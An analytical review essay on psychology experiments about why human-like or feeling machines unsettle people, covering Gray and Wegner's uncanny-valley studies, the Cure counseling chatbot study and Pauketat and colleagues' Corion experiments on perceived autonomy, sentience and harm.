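In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner set out to explain the "uncanny valley". This is Mori's 1970 idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots seem too human and become unnerving. Gray and Wegner suspected that a human-like face unnerves people because it makes a machine seem able to feel.

Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each a 12-second video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Some participants saw its face, while others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw the face reported more unease (1.77 compared with 1.32), though both averages are close to "not at all". They also perceived more experience in the robot, but no more agency. Gray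 and Wegner acknowledge that they found only a correlation between unease and perceived experience.

In their second experiment, they used no face and instead gave 45 people a written description of a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". In one version it was simply a very powerful computer, in another it could plan ahead and control itself, and in a third it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

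In a third experiment, Gray and Wegner showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man who could not feel caused the most unease (2.88, compared with 1.88 for the normal man and 1.98 for the one who could not plan). Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that breaking either expectation is unsettling. Shank and colleagues later gave an explanation with a similar structure, in which signs of a mind clash with the device being programmed.

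The supercomputer result is striking for such a small study, but the two descriptions were not equally strong. Describing the computer as able to feel raised its perceived experience by 3.50 points, while describing it as able to plan raised its perceived agency by only 2.14. Some of the difference in unease could therefore come from the larger change in how people perceived the machine.

A side study also fits the explanation poorly. Gray and Wegner asked 28 Mechanical Turk workers how well words for experience, such as "hunger", and words for agency, such as "self-control", described typical humans and typical computers. The gap between humans and computers was about as wide for agency as for experience. If people think self-control is as foreign to computers as hunger is, a computer with self-control should violate their expectations too. Gray and Wegner answer that unease depends on deeper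 expectations than the ones people express in ratings. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the main evidence for the deeper expectations is the unease itself.

Yam and colleagues (2021) cite Shank's 2019 study alongside Gray and Wegner's as confirming that robots are unnerving when people perceive human-like emotions in them. The 2018 accounts do not confirm this. Some participants reported unease about an AI they perceived as having a mind, but there was no comparison group to show whether perceived experience caused it.

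### Appearance or mind?

Several later experiments are consistent with Gray and Wegner's work. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes one in which people found empathic virtual characters eerier when they believed that an AI rather than a person controlled them. The characters looked equally human and attractive in both cases, so appearance cannot explain the difference.

The strongest challenge comes from Karl MacDorman's 2024 meta-regression in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. A meta-regression combines the results of many studies and checks which study features go with larger effects. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, MacDorman found that a machine's physical appearance often affected eeriness more than descriptions of its experience did. When participants could see the machine as well as read about it, the descriptions made almost no difference. Ratajczyk's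 doctoral thesis includes a virtual-reality study titled "Matter Over Mind".

This weakens the supercomputer experiment as an explanation of how people react to human-like robots, because its participants had nothing to look at. It matters less for Shank's material, because MacDorman still considers mind perception important for AI without a body. Many of the machines in the 2018 accounts, such as automated phone agents and computer opponents, had no face or body to judge.

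An AI's appearance and mind may also interact to make people uneasy. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment by Stein and others in which people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human-like body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, which Jang, Lee and Song published in October 2026, tested the combination in a chat. In the study, 193 Korean students had a counseling session with an AI counselor called Cure. The researchers wrote all of Cure's messages in advance, and the students chose their replies from prepared answers. Some students saw a photograph of a woman beside the messages, and others saw a faceless robotic device. Cure discussed the same hurtful experiences with everyone, but presented them in one of three ways: as general facts, as something another person had told it, or as something it had itself gone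 through and felt bad about.

When Cure looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it passed on someone else's story. Intimacy averaged 4.21 out of 7 in that group, compared with 3.25 for plain facts and 3.45 when Cure described the pain as its own. With the photograph of a woman, intimacy rose as the disclosures became more personal, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. Trust ratings followed a similar but weaker pattern. Students did not find the personal disclosures more inappropriate in any version, so inappropriateness probably does not explain why intimacy was lower when the robotic Cure described the pain as its own.

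All the students knew that Cure was an AI, but only those who saw the robotic device warmed to it less when it claimed to have feelings. Perhaps a human photograph makes people think less about the programming behind the messages. If so, the clash that Shank and colleagues describe depends on both what people know and how strongly something reminds them that they are dealing with a device.

The study is weaker evidence about unease, because Jang and colleagues did not measure how eerie or unsettling students found Cure. Students could have felt less close to the robotic Cure because it unsettled them or because its story was implausible. The results peaked in the group where a robotic Cure told someone else's story, but the researchers had removed 21 suspicious responses from that one group, leaving only 31 people.

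### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues, including Shank, ran three pilot studies with 374 people and four experiments with 2,702. They studied autonomy and sentience instead of agency and experience. Autonomy involves more than planning, since a chess program plans its moves but does not decide to stop playing chess. The researchers preferred sentience to experience because a state such as hunger combines bodily need, sensation and emotion, which go together in animals but might not in an AI.

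In the pilot studies, people associated autonomy with independence, free will and making one's own choices. They associated sentience with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness and free will, so the everyday idea of a sentient machine includes some autonomy.

Participants in the main experiments read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. They then read seven statements about its capacities and a short example in which a cool breeze lowers a room's temperature. In the example, the autonomous version of Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat, while the non-autonomous version stays off until it is time for a new calculation. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the breeze and remains content long afterwards, while the non-sentient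 version feels nothing.

Every participant also read about a bad day at work for Corion, whose boss tells it that it is getting the blame for a mistake and must work overtime while its colleagues can stop. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, including how much they agreed that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

The first experiment compared an autonomous Corion with a non-autonomous one, and the second compared a sentient Corion with a non-sentient one. Both descriptions greatly increased how much mind people perceived, by 1.47 standard deviations for autonomy and 2.14 for sentience. They also made people judge AI as slightly more harmful (by 0.28 and 0.32).

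Participants in the second experiment read nothing about whether Corion was autonomous, but those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy 1.64 standard deviations higher than those who read that it was not. The sentient Corion could have seemed more threatening because participants assumed it was also autonomous, so these figures alone don't establish that autonomy and sentience are about equally threatening.

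### What happens when people read about both

In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues told every participant whether Corion was autonomous (able to act on its own) and whether it was sentient. Corion could be both, only one, or neither. The table gives the effects on perceived mind and perceived harm in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated here from the published F statistics, using d ≈ 2√(F/df), which suits groups of similar size.

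| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on mind | Sentience on mind | Autonomy on harm | Sentience on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 1.47 | not varied | 0.28 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 2.14 | not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.24 | no significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 0.11 | no significant effect |

Sentience still had a much larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people perceived, but only autonomy still significantly changed how harmful they thought AI was. This is consistent with sentience having seemed threatening in the second experiment mainly because people assumed that a feeling machine would also act on its own. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 also pointed to perceived autonomy as the link between sentience and perceived harm.

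Pauketat and colleagues considered two other explanations for the change. Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, so news coverage might have altered what people feared. Its materials also labeled autonomy and sentience separately, which might have confused people who normally think of them together. The researchers removed the labels for Experiment 4, and sentience still had no significant effect on perceived harm, so the labels are unlikely to explain the change. They could not rule out an effect of news coverage.

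The bad day at work may also have affected the results. A Corion that can feel is a more obvious victim of an unfair boss, and sympathy for it could have offset some of the fear. An experiment without the boss, or with one who treats Corion well, would help test this.

The evidence that autonomy is more threatening than sentience is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In Experiment 4, the largest of the four, the effect of autonomy on perceived harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and no two of the four versions of Corion differed significantly. Two effects may not reliably differ from each other even if only one is significant. Experiment 3 offers better support, because people who read about a sentient and autonomous Corion judged AI as more harmful than people who read about one that was only sentient, though this difference was also only just significant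 (p = 0.049).

Pauketat and colleagues also combined the four experiments in a meta-analysis, which found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). The average covers 42 effects on seven outcomes, including perceived mind, moral consideration and support for banning advanced AI. Harm is only one of the seven, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that autonomy affected perceived threat more consistently.

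The threat people perceived did not lead to support for bans. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for them in any experiment. Sentience increased support in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4, so it probably has no dependable effect.

### Feeling uneasy and judging something harmful

Gray and Wegner found that experience made a computer unnerving and agency did not, whereas Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy had the more consistent effect on threat. In Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies*, participants gave the computer that could feel and the ordinary computer the same average agency rating, 1.83. The difference between the findings therefore cannot be explained by participants assuming, on average, that a feeling computer would also act on its own.

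A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Gray and Wegner asked how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out people felt about a particular computer. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI in general might harm people. Someone could be unnerved by a computer that gets hungry without thinking it could hurt anyone, or think a self-directed trading program is dangerous without feeling uneasy about it.

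Because Pauketat and colleagues assigned the descriptions of Corion at random, they can conclude that reading about autonomy or sentience caused the differences in people's answers, which the 2018 accounts could not show. But participants only read about Corion, and they were not asked whether they felt surprised, amused or uneasy, emotions that the 2018 accounts do contain. Agreeing that AI may harm future generations is a judgment about the world, which is different from being startled by a speaker in the kitchen.

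The researchers also point out that a sentient machine with no autonomy is hard to imagine, yet this combination best separates the two capacities. Participants who could not picture such a machine may have answered with something more familiar in mind.

### How much mind people see in newer systems

Corion is an extreme case. People gave the sentient version an average of 69 out of 100 for sentience, compared with 6 for the non-sentient one. Ladak and colleagues had each participant rate about half of a list of 26 entities, which included 14 real AI systems. The AI system with the highest average for experience was Jennie, a robot puppy built to comfort people, which scored 16.87, far below an ant. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, but people clearly rate real machines near the non-sentient end of the range that the Corion experiments covered.

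Fluent conversation did little to change this, since ChatGPT rated about the same as a rock. Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, which Ladak and colleagues put down to its emotional expressiveness. Their paper appeared in spring 2025, and people may see the chatbots of late 2026 differently.

Agency ratings varied more, from 21.85 for Jennie, which rated highest for experience, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by negotiating and deceiving. Cicero and AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, both rated above ChatGPT for agency, perhaps because winning a strategy game looks more like planning than answering a question does. As AI systems begin to browse the web and carry out tasks by themselves, the autonomous Corion becomes easier to compare with real systems, but most people still see the sentient Corion as fictional.

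In *The Machine Penalty*, Shank (2025) argues that people value the same outcome less when it comes from an AI than from a human, partly because they compare the two in terms of mind and see less of it in the AI. He doesn't think this is always a mistake. In Missouri S&T's *New psychology book examines how people compare AI versus humans* (2025), he gives the example of a picture painted by someone you care about, whose value depends partly on your relationship with the painter.
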